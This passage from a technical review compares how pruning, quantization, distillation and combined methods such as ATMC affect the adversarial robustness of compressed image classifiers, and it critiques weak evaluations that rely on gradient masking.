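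The distilled network's score is hard to believe. Its teacher scored 0% under PGD with a budget of 0.004 (about 1/255), yet the student scored 58.72% without training on any attacked images. Goldblum and colleagues also distilled a non-robust network on clean images, and their students scored 0%, though at the larger budget of 8/255. They note that an earlier defence based on distillation had only masked gradients, which may have happened here too. The pruned networks' scores were erratic. At 11.2 million parameters, they ranged from 9.25% when pruning started from a ResNet-152 to 49.06% from a ResNet-34.

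The 8-bit networks did best, but this result is no more reliable. Under the strong version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the full-precision ResNet-18 scored 0%, while its 8-bit version scored 87.90%, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images. Shen and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking and concede that comparing quantized networks with the others is "not quite fair". Under salt-and-pepper noise, which needs no gradients, quantization raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 31.67% to 44.84% but lowered ResNet-152's from 65.12% to 58.72%.

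*An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) compared structured pruning with 8-bit quantization and used adversarial training. The researchers chose a pruning level of 80% because a small network pruned that much performed about as well as its 8-bit version, so the two methods are matched by accuracy rather than by cost. Deleting 80% of the filters in every layer also removes 80% of the next layer's inputs, so most layers keep only about 4% of their weights and multiply-adds.

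On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 35.31% immediately after pruning and 58.08% immediately after quantization, apparently under 20-step PGD. After three more epochs of adversarial training, the pruned network reached 57.13% and the quantized network 57.23%. In this comparison, pruning with the extra training kept about as much robustness as quantization and reduced computation far more.

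Thorsteinsson and colleagues' larger experiments used two of AutoAttack's four attacks and gave less consistent results. On SVHN, a WideResNet-50 (a wider version of ResNet-50) scored 38.76% after quantization and 35.46% after pruning. On CIFAR-100, it scored 4.09% after quantization and 11.88% after pruning, but only 3.09% with ordinary adversarial training and no compression. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reaches about 24% on CIFAR-100, so the uncompressed baseline was poorly trained. They acknowledge that their training on this dataset was suboptimal.

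Adversarially fine-tuning a compressed network takes much less time than full adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning took about 10 minutes, while full training took about 118.

### ATMC

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, combined three kinds of compression in one optimisation problem. Their method, ATMC (adversarially trained model compression), writes each layer's weight matrix as

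$$W = UV + C.$$

The product $UV$ is a factorization, which can describe a large matrix with fewer numbers, and $C$ corrects its errors. ATMC minimises the adversarial training loss while limiting both pruning and quantization. The pruning limit allows at most $k$ non-zero entries across all the matrices, and the quantization limit allows at most $2^b$ different non-zero values in each matrix, which need not be evenly spaced.

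Satisfying both limits at once is difficult, so ATMC uses ADMM, as Ye and colleagues did for pruning. It maintains one copy of the weights for each limit. After each adversarial training update, ATMC keeps only the $k$ largest entries in the first copy. In the second, it groups the values into $2^b$ clusters, plus one fixed at zero, and replaces each value with its cluster's average.

Gui and colleagues compared ATMC with two simpler methods on CIFAR-10. One pruned a robust ResNet-34 by magnitude and then retrained it, while the other pruned it during adversarial training. These are the accuracies under 7-step PGD at 8/255:

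| Method | 0.5% of weights kept | 0.3% kept | 0.1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, then retraining | 45.69% | 42.47% | 33.98% |
| Pruning during adversarial training | 48.13% | 45.59% | 35.32% |
| ATMC, 32 bits | 48.75% | 46.45% | 36.08% |
| ATMC, 8 bits | 48.10% | 44.86% | 35.29% |

Most of ATMC's advantage comes from pruning during adversarial training, which added 1.3 to 3.1 points. Factorization added less than one point, and 8-bit quantization subtracted about as much. ATMC's absolute scores are probably too high, since they were measured with a weak 7-step attack.

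Choosing the quantization levels during training helped most in very sparse networks. On SVHN, Gui and colleagues compared 8-bit ATMC with a version that was trained at 32 bits and then rounded to evenly spaced levels. ATMC was 1.0 point more robust with 1% of the weights kept (69.54% against 68.55%) and 5.0 points more robust with 0.1% kept (40.28% against 35.33%).

The published compression ratios don't count the space needed to store the positions of the remaining weights. At 0.5% density, the ResNet-34 keeps about 106,000 weights, which take 106 kB at 8 bits each, or 1/800 of the original 85 MB. Storing their positions would take at least another 120 kB, so the true reduction is at most about 375-fold.

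### Combining methods in stages

Compression methods can also be applied one after another. After deleting 99% of a VGG-16's weights with HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues rounded the network to 8 bits, which lowered clean accuracy by only about half a point. The quantized network's robustness is less certain, because they tested it with the gradient-free Square Attack and with attacks made for the 32-bit network instead of running PGD on it.

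| Bits | Clean accuracy | Attack made for the 32-bit network | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73.1% | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 72.7% | 51.0% | 61.2% |
| 6 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 65.4% |

Accuracy under Square Attack rose by 13 points as precision fell, which suggests that rounding was obstructing the attack's search. PGD with the straight-through estimator would be a better test. Sehwag and colleagues also describe the rounding as a further fourfold compression, but it shrinks only the weights' values, not their positions. Counting both, the reduction is at most about 2.5-fold.

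Pruning a network that is already compact works less well. After HYDRA removed 99% of MobileNetV2's weights, its accuracy under PGD was 26.4%, compared with 41.6% for a ResNet-18 at the same sparsity. The MobileNetV2 had about 23,000 weights left, a fifth as many as the ResNet-18.

PwoA, one of the pruning methods in Piras and colleagues' benchmark, also uses a robust teacher. It prunes a robust network and then uses the original network to teach the pruned one. HARP started from the same ResNet-18 but retrained it adversarially. The two were about equally robust at 90% sparsity (45.35% for PwoA and 45.40% for HARP), but at 99%, PwoA fell to 28.95% while HARP stayed at 45.50%. PwoA's clean accuracy fell by only 7 points over the same range, so its pruned networks still classified unattacked inputs fairly well.

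*Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) trains one network to keep its certified robustness at several levels of pruning or quantization, so that a developer can adapt it to different devices without retraining. The paper reports about the same certified robustness as uncompressed baselines. *Two is Better than One* (2025) prunes copies of one network by different criteria and combines their predictions. This may recover some robustness, but running every network in the ensemble uses up part of the computation saved by pruning.

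### Tests on deployed networks

Compression studies often simulate low precision on an ordinary graphics card, but the deployed network may behave differently. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, checked this for networks that classify brain signals recorded from the scalp. They compared full precision, 50% pruning and two kinds of 8-bit quantization, then ran a quantized version in TensorRT, Nvidia's software for deploying trained networks. Its predictions on clean and attacked inputs matched those of the simulated version 95% to 98% of the time.

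One of the two architectures, EEGNet, scored 22% to 24% under PGD in every version, so neither pruning nor quantization made a clear difference. But random guessing would score about 25% on the dataset's four classes, so these networks had little robustness to lose, and the result may not carry over to robust ones. Attacks made for the full-precision network worked almost as well on the 8-bit version, so keeping the deployed version secret would have offered little protection.

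In *Robust Knowledge Distillation for Resource-Constrained Applications*, Kaundanya, Cesar and colleagues (2026) studied student networks small enough for microcontrollers. Distillation still improved accuracy, and it helped more when the teacher was closer to the student in size. Their robustness tests used image corruptions such as those in CIFAR-100-C, not deliberate attacks.

### A fair comparison

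A fair comparison would start all three methods from the same robust network and give them the same training images and total training computation, including the computation used to generate attacks. It would then set separate limits on file size and on running time measured on a particular device. File size should include the positions of pruned weights and any table of quantization levels.

With a limit of about 9 MB, for example, the candidates could be a 32-bit MobileNetV2, a 6-bit ResNet-18 and an 8-bit WideResNet-34-10 with 95% of its weights deleted. With a limit of 187 million multiply-adds, structured pruning would have to reduce the WideResNet to about 12% of its width, leaving about 650,000 weights, less than a third as many as MobileNetV2.

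The comparison should also include simple pruning methods. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the benefit of specialised robust pruning over weight-based pruning as marginal in recent benchmarks. That claim is too broad for very sparse networks. At 99% sparsity in Piras and colleagues' benchmark, HARP beat magnitude pruning with LAMP by 8.5 points.

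The comparison should test every network with AutoAttack, and quantized networks also with attacks that use the straight-through estimator. Each small architecture needs a baseline trained without the large network, using the same data and rule for choosing a checkpoint. The comparison also needs several random seeds, because the best methods often differ by only two or three points.
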